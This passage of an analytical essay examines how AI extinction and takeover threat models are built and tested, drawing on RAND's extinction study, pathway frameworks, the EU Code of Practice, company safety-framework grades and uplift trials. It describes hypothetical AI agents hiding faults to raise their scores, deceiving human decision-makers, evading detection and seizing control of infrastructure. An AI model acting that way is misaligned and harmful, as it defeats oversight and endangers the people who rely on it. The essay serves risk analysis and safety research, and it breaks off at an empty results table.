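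A small formula shows how much a conditional threat model establishes. If A stands for the assumptions,

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". A conditional threat model addresses only P(catastrophe | A). Suppose, with invented numbers, that two readers both accept a figure of 10 per cent for it. One thinks the assumptions have a 30 per cent chance of being true, so for her they add 3 percentage points to the total risk. The other gives them 1 per cent, and for him they add a tenth of a point. The two readers agree about everything in the scenario and disagree only about where it starts.

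Conditional scenarios are legitimate. Bales compares his own to the work of NASA engineers, who look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without having to prove that a mission will fail. An engineer who wants to protect a grid can use a conditional scenario as it stands, but it isn't enough to support telling the public that AI will probably kill everyone, because that claim also depends on P(A), the probability of the assumption. The usual mistake is to work out what would follow from an assumption and then state the result without the assumption.

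An assumption can also be too generous. If a scenario starts with an AI system that can overcome any defence, every later step is trivial, and the scenario has assumed what critics wanted it to argue for.

### The AI system and the people around it

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest five properties for describing an AI system that acts more or less on its own. Capability is what it can do. Autonomy is how far it can choose and carry out actions without approval. Access covers the tools, accounts and people through which it can affect the outside world. Persistence is how long its activity continues and what carries over from one task to the next. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to change plans when they do. They don't mean that every catastrophe must involve all five, since a system with very little autonomy could still help a person who wants to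 do harm.

Access is easy to neglect because writers are tempted to explain everything an AI system does by its intelligence. An AI system that understands power engineering better than anyone still can't open a circuit breaker unless someone has connected it to one. The grid example provides this access in its first step, when the company hands over control. Access can also be indirect. An AI system that can read a database but not change it can still write a recommendation that an employee may act on.

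A scenario also has to explain why its particular AI system, trained in a particular way, ends up with a particular aim. Researchers have proved that in some mathematical models the best strategy for many goals involves keeping options open or gaining power. But as Sienicki and Sienicki note, those proofs depend on the assumptions of the models, and they don't show that a trained AI system will follow the best strategy. So a scenario can't rely on them alone. The grid example gives a reason for the agent's aim, though it may be wrong: the agent hides faults because honest reports lead to repairs that lower its score.

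A scenario should describe the people involved as carefully as it describes the AI. Many scenarios treat humanity as a single actor that builds the AI, trusts it and then fails to stop it, but different people do those things, for different reasons. Some may want to cause harm, in which case the AI system could work exactly as its makers intended. Others rush because a competitor is rushing, or assume that another department is responsible for safety. The grid example includes a company and its engineers but no regulator, so it doesn't explain what the regulator did during the five years the company took to dismiss most of its control-room staff.

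### Steps, barriers and responses

Each step needs an enabling condition, which is something in the starting point or the earlier steps that makes it possible. The writer also has to decide how finely to divide the story. "The AI takes over the power grid" is too coarse because it combines claims about software, company management and law that no single expert could assess. A sensible rule is to start a new step whenever a different kind of expert would have to judge what happens or a different barrier could stop it. Finer divisions mostly add narrative detail that doesn't help readers assess the scenario.

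Next, the writer has to explain why each barrier fails. Several independent safeguards are unlikely to all fail, so a careful writer looks for a shared cause rather than taking the common shortcut of having them fail one after another. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that checks can fail together when they rely on the same model, data, infrastructure or mistaken assumption. Engineers have to allow for the same problem in fault-tree calculations. In the grid example, the shared cause is the company's trust in the agent, which leads it to dismiss the engineers who could have run the grid by hand and to accept fault reports that nobody checks. The automatic cut-offs are a separate barrier, and the example doesn't really explain why they save only part of the equipment.

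Some authors deliberately leave out barriers to catastrophe. Bales considers only how things could go wrong, so he doesn't discuss the possibility that AI helps the defenders of computer networks more than the attackers. He is open about this limit and acknowledges that a full evaluation would also have to consider AI's benefits. The limit is fair for a paper, but a reader estimating how likely the catastrophe is would also have to consider how AI could help defenders.

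Human response is a separate question from barriers because most barriers exist beforehand, while people improvise. A response works only if someone recognises the problem, has enough time to act and has a practical way to stop it. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, an organisation may have the authority to shut an AI system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards. The grid company is in that position by step 4.

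Writers tend to make people either helpless or perfectly organised, depending on the ending they want. The grid example makes people too helpless. The engineers the company dismissed are presumably still alive, and many would remember how to run a grid. Neighbouring countries might send generators, and armies could deliver water. The scenario would have to explain why all that help is too small or too late to prevent several million deaths.

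### Material conditions, and what would count against a step

Every step uses something, such as money, electricity, machine parts or working hours. In the grid example, the incentive is clear enough, since a company saves money by employing fewer engineers. A manufacturer could quickly confirm or correct the claim that replacement equipment takes months to build.

AI systems also have material needs. An AI could easily copy itself thousands of times, but the copies might not do the work of thousands of experts, because each needs computing power, energy and maintenance, and they may make the same mistakes or coordinate badly. Whether the AI loses its own electricity matters a great deal in a scenario about extinction, though hardly at all in one about a blackout. Researchers at RAND list the ability to keep running without human maintenance as one of four requirements for extinction. It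 is also a mistake to treat today's costs as fixed. A scenario set in 2040 may reasonably assume cheaper robots, as long as the assumption is explicit.

Finally, the writer should name something that would count against each step. Extinction can't be the test, for obvious reasons. Sienicki and Sienicki propose narrower quantities that researchers can actually measure:

- the chance that someone detects a specified dangerous behaviour in time
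- the chance that an intervention succeeds, given timely detection
- the chance that people preserve or restore essential functions after a specified disruption

Each needs a definite set of tasks, a definite arrangement of tools and permissions, an observation period and a criterion for success. An alarm should count as a success only if it goes off "in time", meaning while a response could still work.

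Researchers could run the test suggested earlier for step 3 of the grid example on a simulated grid. If many kinds of agents kept reporting faults honestly even when this lowered their scores, the step would look much weaker. A step is probably too vague if its writer can't think of any observation that would weaken it.

### Chin's pathway to extinction

Chin offers a method for filling in part of this list. The analyst first names a hazard, an event (something that happens or changes) and a consequence. Chin usually treats one of the AI model's capabilities as the hazard, because the same capability can be useful or harmful depending on how people use it. The analyst then draws a flowchart from the hazard to concrete harms, adds other factors that contribute to the risk, and looks for places where a countermeasure could interrupt the sequence.

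Two of Chin's six pathways concern loss of control, one sudden and one gradual. As the text describes it, the sudden one goes like this:

1. Developers build and deploy an AI system that rapidly becomes superintelligent, perhaps by improving itself (the hazard).
2. The system, whose goals conflict with human interests, creates biological weapons and builds drones (the event).
3. Humanity goes extinct (the consequence).

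The table compares that description with the nine questions.

| Question | What Chin's text provides for the sudden pathway |
|---|---|
| Endpoint and time span | Extinction; no dates |
| Starting point | Rapid progress to superintelligence, without the stages in between |
| Capabilities, aims and access | Superintelligent and misaligned; access blank |
| Human actors | Blank, apart from developers who could stop |
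| Steps and what makes them possible | The steps; how the AI obtains laboratories and factories is blank |
| Barriers and why they fail | Halting development in time; why this fails is blank |
| Human response | Blank, apart from a historical comparison |
| Economic and material conditions | Blank |
| Observations against each step | Blank |

The historical comparison is the 1973 military coup in Chile. Chin notes that President Allende's coalition had gained votes only six months earlier, but he could do little to prevent the armed forces from defecting. The coup shows that an established government can quickly lose control to a secretive and capable opponent. However, the Chilean army already had soldiers, weapons and bases, and the AI pathway does not explain where these would come from.

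Chin is not to blame for all the gaps, since the pathway condenses "AI 2027", a much longer narrative, and Chin openly calls it fictitious and says some people may find the exact route unrealistic. Chin says the details are missing because people who worry about sudden loss of control mostly want to prevent superintelligence or make sure that it shares human goals, so they have little use for a detailed account of what happens afterwards. This is close to Soares's position, and it does not answer Marcus's question.

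In Chin's gradual pathway, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. This pathway includes more detail about economic conditions. Most of its countermeasures come late in the chain, because companies and customers want capable AI and are unlikely to give it up.

The method works less well where no particular event sets off the harm, as do other attempts to describe gradual change as a single sequence of steps. Chin says only that any event could trigger a war between countries racing to develop AI, a claim nobody could test. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart shows only one way for a risk to unfold, and doesn't assign probabilities or severities to any of them.

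### An argument for every arrow

A flowchart can make weak reasoning look orderly, because an arrow takes up the same space on the page whether there is a good argument behind it or none. Sienicki and Sienicki try to prevent this by requiring a separate argument for each arrow, which may rest on evidence or on theory. They call this a pathway-and-barrier approach. For an existential outcome that comes about through a catastrophe, they draw the following chain:

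1. A hazardous process involving AI begins.
2. It has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. Attempts to preserve or rebuild what people need also fail.
7. Humanity reaches an existential endpoint.

In the grid example, the hidden faults begin the process, the heat wave turns them into equipment failures, and the blackout spreads because the same agent runs the whole grid. The lack of engineers partly explains why no one intervenes. But the scenario affects only one continent and gives no reason to think that people would never recover.

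Chin's sudden pathway has a different gap. It describes a hazardous process and some real-world effects (weapons and drones), then goes straight to extinction. The chain has five transitions between those effects and extinction, and Chin doesn't argue separately for any of them. Sienicki and Sienicki allow some transitions to happen together, so a defender could say that a superintelligent system would accomplish all five at once. But then one argument has to support all five transitions, and it needs to be very strong.

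They also list barriers that could fail if the AI system itself goes wrong. Developers might not give it the intended goals, tests might miss the problem, limits on its access might not hold, and companies or governments might allow it to operate. Intervention and recovery might then fail too. The barriers need not all fail, or fail in that order. For instance, testers may identify a danger and the company may release the system regardless, in which case better tests would not have helped much.

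The chain doesn't fit every route. People might gradually hand over their decisions until they had permanently lost the ability to take them back, without any catastrophe on the way. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two routes apart with a formula, given here in slightly simpler notation:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the existential endpoints, C is a specified catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding all the endpoints if C happens. The formula's last term covers permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe. An analyst who studies only catastrophes effectively sets that term to zero and should say so.

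The formula also shows that a scenario that describes only how bad things would be after a disaster can give the wrong idea of whether people are getting safer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe from which people would recover and a 2 per cent chance of one from which they wouldn't. Then P(C) is 10 per cent and Q is 80 per cent. A new safeguard cuts the chance of a recoverable catastrophe to 2 per cent and of an unrecoverable one to 1.5 per cent. Q falls to about 57 per cent, so people would be less likely to recover if a catastrophe happened, even though the chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe has dropped from 2 per cent to 1.5.

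Some of the paper's other mathematics is less useful. The paper defines a gap between the capabilities of AI and people's capacity to control it, as one quantity minus the other, but concedes that neither has an agreed scale, so nobody could calculate the gap for a real AI system. It also explicitly declines to give a detailed account of how humanity would end or an estimate of how likely that is. For a critic who asks for a scenario, the paper provides a good template, but most of the links between its steps still need supporting arguments.

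### What the EU's Code requires

Companies that build the most advanced AI models now face an official request for scenarios. The EU's AI Act gives them duties concerning "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from such models, and the Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil those duties. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. Companies may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to the site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025. Enforcement by the European Commission, which can include requests for information and recalls of models, begins on 2 August 2026.

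A company that signs the Code agrees to identify the systemic risks that stem from its model, develop scenarios for each, and then analyse each risk, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The analysis includes gathering information that doesn't depend on the model, testing the model, modelling the risk and estimating it. It is meant to help the company decide whether the risk is acceptable. Risk engineers also recommend developing scenarios before estimating risk.

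Chin quotes a March 2025 draft of the Code that defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a model's risks might materialise. The draft's four kinds of risk were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. So the experts who wrote it wanted pathways for loss of control too, although Chin finds that people tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios when the loss of control is sudden.

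Under the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that their risk modelling will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their AI models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere. But "state of the art" is a demanding standard only if someone is already doing risk modelling well.

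The chapter also applies only to companies that provide the models. In the grid example, the company that dismissed its engineers would have no duties under it, although the whole disaster depends on that decision. The model provider can list such a dismissal as a risk, but it can't reverse it. Chin argues more generally that many risk pathways lie partly outside the control of the people who build AI models.

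### What companies' frameworks leave out

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded them all in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025. SaferAI used 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 per cent means that a framework doesn't mention the matter, and 50 per cent means that it covers it decently but with important gaps. The figures below come from a 2026 revision.

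| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% |
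| Median | 18% | 16% | 21% |

Risk modelling is the part of risk identification that most resembles writing scenarios. Meta scored 41 per cent on it, xAI scored 31 per cent, and the other companies scored between 4 and 29 per cent. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Meta names a catastrophic outcome, describes a scenario that leads to it and lists the capabilities that would enable it. xAI sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon, and SaferAI considers this the best current practice in the industry.

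No company publishes a probability or a severity for any of its risk models. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score, and Cohere rates various harms from low to very high, but neither company connects those ratings to a scenario, so they have the same problem as a bare p(doom).

A company can also describe a detailed pathway without having good barriers. xAI sets out the most explicit steps of any company but has the lowest score for risk treatment, the measures that are supposed to interrupt those steps. Barriers against loss of control are weak at nearly every company, with a median score of 6 per cent for the processes that would show that an AI system isn't going to act against its makers' intentions. Ten of the twelve companies score 10 per cent or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled, so their scenarios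 could become out of date without anyone there noticing.

These scores have limits, most of which SaferAI's researchers point out. They graded only what the frameworks contain, so a company may do much more in private, or much less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. The standard they used is largely their own organisation's, and SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Other graders disagree about the ranking. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Anthropic's score is for a policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, it's fairly easy to check whether a public document contains a step-by-step scenario, so the results on that point are probably reliable.

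The scarcity of scenarios has already affected what companies prepare for. Cohere's framework excludes AI systems that act or copy themselves without permission, partly because studies of such risks often lack "clear theoretical threat models". A developer can reasonably ask for a threat model before spending money on a threat, but if every developer waited for someone else to write one, no developer would do that work.

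## Testing whether the physical steps could cause extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examines Marcus's question of how machines that wanted to kill everyone would do it. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that their hypothesis was "No scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to be such a threat, and they looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

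A single good scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failed scenarios can't prove it, because someone could still describe one that works. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easier to defend, because even a scenario with a 50% chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive.

The researchers counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a global catastrophe or societal collapse that left survivors didn't qualify. They asked whether an AI system's attempt to kill everyone could succeed, not whether a system would make one. Their study is therefore conditional in Bales's sense, and a reader who is sure that AI will never turn hostile can still accept its results.

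RAND sends its research reports to peer reviewers before publication, but this report hasn't been through a journal's peer review. Even the Existential Risk Observatory, which rejects RAND's conclusion, considers the full report more nuanced than Vermeer's short commentary on it.

### How many survivors are enough

To compare a disaster with Vermeer's minimum of a few thousand survivors, let N be the number of people alive beforehand and d the share of them who die. Then

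Survivors = N × (1 − d)

With a world population of 8.3 billion, this gives:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4.15 billion |
| 99 per cent | 83 million |
| 99.99 per cent | 830,000 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 8,300 |
| 99.99999 per cent | 830 |

If one person in a million survived a disaster, about 8,300 people would be left, which is more than Vermeer's minimum. That threshold is rough because the survivors' location also matters. Two thousand people on a fertile island with seeds and tools might do better than 8,300 in groups of thirty on different continents.

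According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's researchers also warn that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived the first disaster. A scenario could therefore reach extinction without killing everyone directly, but the writer would have to include the later catastrophe as a step and explain why it happens before the population recovers.

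*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a looser endpoint than RAND, classifying events in which AI leads to the deaths of "all or almost all" humans. A plague that killed 99.99 per cent of people would presumably qualify, but it would not meet RAND's test because more than 800,000 people would survive.

### Nuclear weapons

RAND's team supposed that an AI system could launch all of the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 held by nine countries. To kill everyone directly, each warhead would have to kill almost 700,000 people on average. A few aimed at the largest cities might kill that many, but most of humanity is too spread out for the rest to do so.

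The team then considered the indirect effects. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

The comparison with the meteor suggests that a nuclear winter would be milder than one particular mass extinction, but not that people would survive it. A better argument would be based on how much food people could still grow, store or catch, and where.

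Most of the other assessments agree, including ÓhÉigeartaigh's and RAND's own Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment from 2024. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, says the arsenals could perhaps kill half of humanity, mainly through famine. His estimate appears in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a reprint of his September 2026 article for The Conversation.

Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports a gloomier assessment by a Lancet commission of dozens of experts, who say nuclear conflict has "extinction potential" this century. The reasoning it quotes is that famine would affect every region, including those far from the war. This explains how a war could become a global catastrophe, but not how it would kill everyone, since a famine can reach every region and still leave survivors in each. The two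 assessments may not differ much, since an editorial published with the commission's analysis calls the likelihood low and Vermeer says only that some people would probably survive.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the weapons to be used, because the command systems have strict safeguards. This could change if a government made AI part of its decision chain or an AI system gained unauthorised access. RAND also considered an AI that deceives the people who decide whether to use the weapons.

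Khlaaf and Walsh draw opposite lessons from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged nuclear equipment in Iran that had no internet connection. In the CNN report carried by Scripps News, Khlaaf stresses that somebody had to bring the worm in on a USB drive, while Walsh stresses that it got in. The two points are compatible, because cutting a system off from the internet forces an attacker to find a person who will help, knowingly or not. Whether an attacker can get past that isolation matters a great deal to a scenario that ends in catastrophe, but much less to one that ends in extinction if, as RAND's team believes, even launching the entire nuclear stockpile would not kill everyone.

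### Heat-trapping gases

Vermeer's team doesn't think AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

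The Sociable quotes the report as calling this case "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers found that the heating could kill everyone, but their hypothesis stands because they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

The main obstacle is keeping the work secret. An AI system would have to organise the production, evade international monitoring and conceal the effects. Producing 300 million tonnes over twenty years would require 15 million tonnes a year, made in factories that use raw materials, electricity and workers. A scenario would have to explain why nobody investigated those factories, or why nobody could close them once the world began to heat up.

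### Pathogens

RAND's conclusion is least certain for pandemics. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls them a plausible extinction threat. His team thinks that someone could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. According to The Sociable, the report's conclusion is more cautious, because the researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely and could not rule it out.

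They see the main obstacle in communities that cut themselves off when they learn what is happening. A slightly longer version of the formula explains why those communities matter so much. If a is the share of people infected and f is the share of infected people who die, then

Survivors = N × (1 − a × f)

Suppose the disease kills everyone who catches it, so f is 1, but one person in a thousand is never exposed to it. More than 8 million people would survive, even though the disease is as deadly as possible. The AI system would have to find the isolated groups and kill them in some other way, after most of the people who kept the power stations running had died.

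Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that the work would get that far. He tells CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that making a virus is like building with Lego without the instructions. The order of assembly, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the whole thing. If these details didn't matter, he says, designing drugs would be very easy. Drug design is an inexact comparison, because a drug has to be safe for patients but doesn't have to reach every person on Earth.

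Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies that a much smarter AI could trick a human into building and releasing a virus. Scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run. Soares suggests that an AI system might use an automated laboratory instead. These replies explain who or what would do the work, but Xing also doubts that the work would succeed, and a tricked human would face the same difficulties in the laboratory. A superintelligent system would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it is hard to say how many fewer, because some facts about living things can be learned only from experiments, which take time and can fail.

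Xing's objection is therefore strongest against an AI that must succeed quickly and in secret, because each failure uses up materials and gives people another chance to notice. An AI that had decades to work and no need to hide could try again.

Walsh's objection is about the disease itself. Viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly, he writes, and a very deadly virus tends to spread less because its victims die before they can infect many others. He calls this a rule of biology. COVID-19 killed less than 1 per cent of humanity, and the Black Death killed more than a third of Europe. (Walsh puts the Black Death in the 13th century, but it reached Europe in the 14th.)

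These figures are far below the thresholds for extinction. But the rule is a tendency with exceptions, and it is based on natural diseases. RAND's researchers evidently think that someone could design a disease that doesn't follow it. Vermeer's article doesn't explain why, and a full public explanation would be an information hazard of the kind Bostrom describes, so specialists would have to settle this disagreement privately. Even if Walsh and Xing are both wrong, the isolated communities would still be an obstacle to extinction.

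The report also considers several methods used together. Many of the same people would survive more than one method, because a remote island, for example, offers some protection from both a plague and a nuclear war. If surviving one method gave no advantage against another, and each of two methods spared one person in 10,000, only about 83 people would survive both. Because survivors overlap, a scenario that combines methods has to explain what happens to the people who are hardest to reach by any of them.

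### Would an AI need all four capabilities?

From these cases RAND's team concluded that an AI system would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles
3. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection

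Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of these four would fail, but the cases don't show that all four are necessary. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

RAND's researchers say that extinction wouldn't be plausible in any of the three cases unless "an actor" intended it, and the actor could be a person. According to the Los Angeles Times, they imagined humans overseeing and carrying out the biological attack. A scenario like that doesn't require the AI to have a hostile objective of its own.

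Soares describes how extinction could happen without anyone intending it. If AI systems have a goal that more computers would help them achieve, and no reason to keep the planet habitable, he expects them to transform it until people can't survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar route through indifference. RAND didn't test this possibility, because it started each of its three cases with a known weapon or threat and assessed whether that could kill everyone. Extinction needs intent in those cases, but that doesn't show it always would.

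Physical control seems necessary, since software can't kill anyone unless something happens outside the computer, but people can supply that control. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI system could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed. A very persuasive AI may need few machines of its own, at least for a while.

Whether the AI has to outlast its human maintainers depends on the case. In the plague case, RAND's researchers expect the infrastructure that AI now relies on to shut down once enough people have died, which would leave no AI to pursue the survivors. In the greenhouse-gas case, the gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped running. The report's list of minimum capabilities for that case, as given in The Sociable, doesn't include surviving without maintainers.

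An AI needs to deceive people only while they could stop it if they knew what it was doing. A government that deliberately gives an AI system a role in nuclear decisions has given it access without being deceived. RAND's researchers say that nobody could release enough of the gases by accident, because the operation would involve hiding it from human observers. If the observers could not intervene, the AI would have no need to hide the operation, and the heating could be a by-product of something else.

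So physical means of some kind are the only item on the list that every scenario needs. The list is still useful because a writer should either include each of the other three items or explain why the AI in the scenario could do without it.

### What changes if the AI gains control first

In RAND's cases an AI system tries to kill everyone while people still run the world. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks this is the wrong order of events. Its argument runs:

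1. Taking control of a population usually requires killing only a small part of it.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could take control of humanity, by force, persuasion or both.
3. Once it had control, it would face no effective resistance and no deadline.
4. So it could then cause extinction by any means and over any period, if it wanted to.

The Observatory supports the opening claim with the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the country to surrender. The example is real but selective. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, a much larger share of the population, and Britain fought on. The Netherlands also had a German army on its soil, and after the surrender Germany relied on Dutch officials to run the country. An AI system without an army would need some substitute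 for the soldiers, and one without robots would need people to keep working for it.

Still, the order of events makes a great difference to the obstacles that RAND identified.

| Obstacle in RAND's cases | If an AI system already had control |
|---|---|
| Too few nuclear warheads | It could have people or machines build more |
| Communities that isolate themselves | It could search for them for as long as it liked |
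| Monitoring of industrial gases | Inspectors could no longer close a factory |
| Loss of electricity and maintenance | People could maintain it until robots were ready |
| The need to hide its intentions | It would have little left to hide |

These obstacles exist only because people can resist or an AI system has to hurry, so the Observatory's conclusion largely follows if an AI can gain lasting control. Such control would also weaken Xing's objection, since failed experiments would then only delay the AI. The Observatory adds that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of threat.

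The difficult part is explaining how an AI would gain control. The Observatory proposes that an AI might manipulate people's beliefs through the media until they didn't resist. It calls this speculative and says that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it, which won't satisfy Khlaaf. When the Observatory posted its reply on LessWrong, a commenter asked for a concrete example and pointed out that RAND had chosen a narrow question on purpose. The Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can kill it even with simple technology, as historical genocides have shown. That supports the step from control to killing, which the commenter had also questioned, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain control. The genocides also depended on large numbers of people who were willing to kill others and expected to survive.

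Walsh's objection to Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips is more relevant here than his objection about viruses. He says the story confuses intelligence with power. Paperclip factories would need planning permission, opponents would go to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers, as people increasingly do against data centres. These obstacles are a real barrier to an AI that acts openly and against people's wishes, but a much weaker one if people want what the AI is building. Soares imagines robots that build power stations and factories, most of which could have planning permission, and then make more robots, until people "silently cross the point of no return" and can no longer switch the machines off.

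Control wouldn't make extinction inevitable either. An AI system might keep people alive because they were useful, or because it had no reason to kill them, leaving humanity permanently disempowered but without mass death. RAND set aside the question of what an AI would want, and the Observatory's reply raises it again.

The order of events also affects which precautions make sense. Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and funding research on AI safety. He opposes stopping AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a judgement about how much risk the benefits are worth, which estimates of warheads or survivors cannot settle. His measures against particular weapons would be valuable even if AI never threatened anyone. But an AI system that had already taken control could undo them,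 so someone who accepts the Observatory's argument would give priority to measures that prevent AI from taking control.

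## Checking single steps against evidence from existing systems

RAND's researchers could work through their cases on paper because warheads, gases and remote communities already exist. Scenarios also include steps that depend on what AI systems can do, and researchers have tested several of these on real systems. One step might be that a person with no laboratory training makes a virus in two months because a chatbot guides her. That claim is specific enough to compare with an experiment, and each difference between the two limits how far the result supports the step.

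### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something close to that claim in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on five tasks that together approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

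The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI didn't visibly help people finish, but only nine people finished in total. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

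The researchers calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The result would therefore be non-significant 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95 per cent of the time if it had no effect. A reader who thought these two possibilities equally likely, and who judged only by whether the result was statistically significant, should lower her probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to 64/(64 + 95), or about 40 per cent, which is a small change for such a large trial.

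Some of the other results favoured AI. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group got through. Using a statistical model that pools all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they used this analysis only because so few people had finished. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Xing's point about how many practical details have to go right.

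A novice who wanted to make a pathogen would also have to get access to an equipped laboratory, obtain materials and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the trial's participants had to do. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, or how much newer models help anyone, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. The trial weakens a scenario in which a chatbot from mid-2025 enables beginners to do a virologist's work, but it doesn't prove that AI adds nothing to the danger.

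Other evidence is less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, included a study in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in which non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recreating a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as almost five times more likely, but that confuses odds with probability. If 20 per cent of the group without AI had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent of the group with AI succeeded, which is less than three times as likely.

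AI could help a lot with writing instructions but little with the later step of carrying them out. However, Transformer also reports that AISI's internal studies found novices succeeding at hard laboratory tasks with AI. AISI wrote that it aimed to release more of its laboratory results, but without the numbers, outsiders can't compare them with the trial. None of this work addresses what RAND's team saw as the main obstacle, reaching communities that have isolated themselves.

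### Attacks on simulated companies

In many scenarios, an AI agent breaks into an organisation's computers. To test whether models can do this, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, and a model may read and write up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in one run.

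In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic model became the first to finish the whole attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model. A harder network called "Zero Energy" followed in December.

| Simulated network | Date of report (2026) | Model | Runs that finished the attack |
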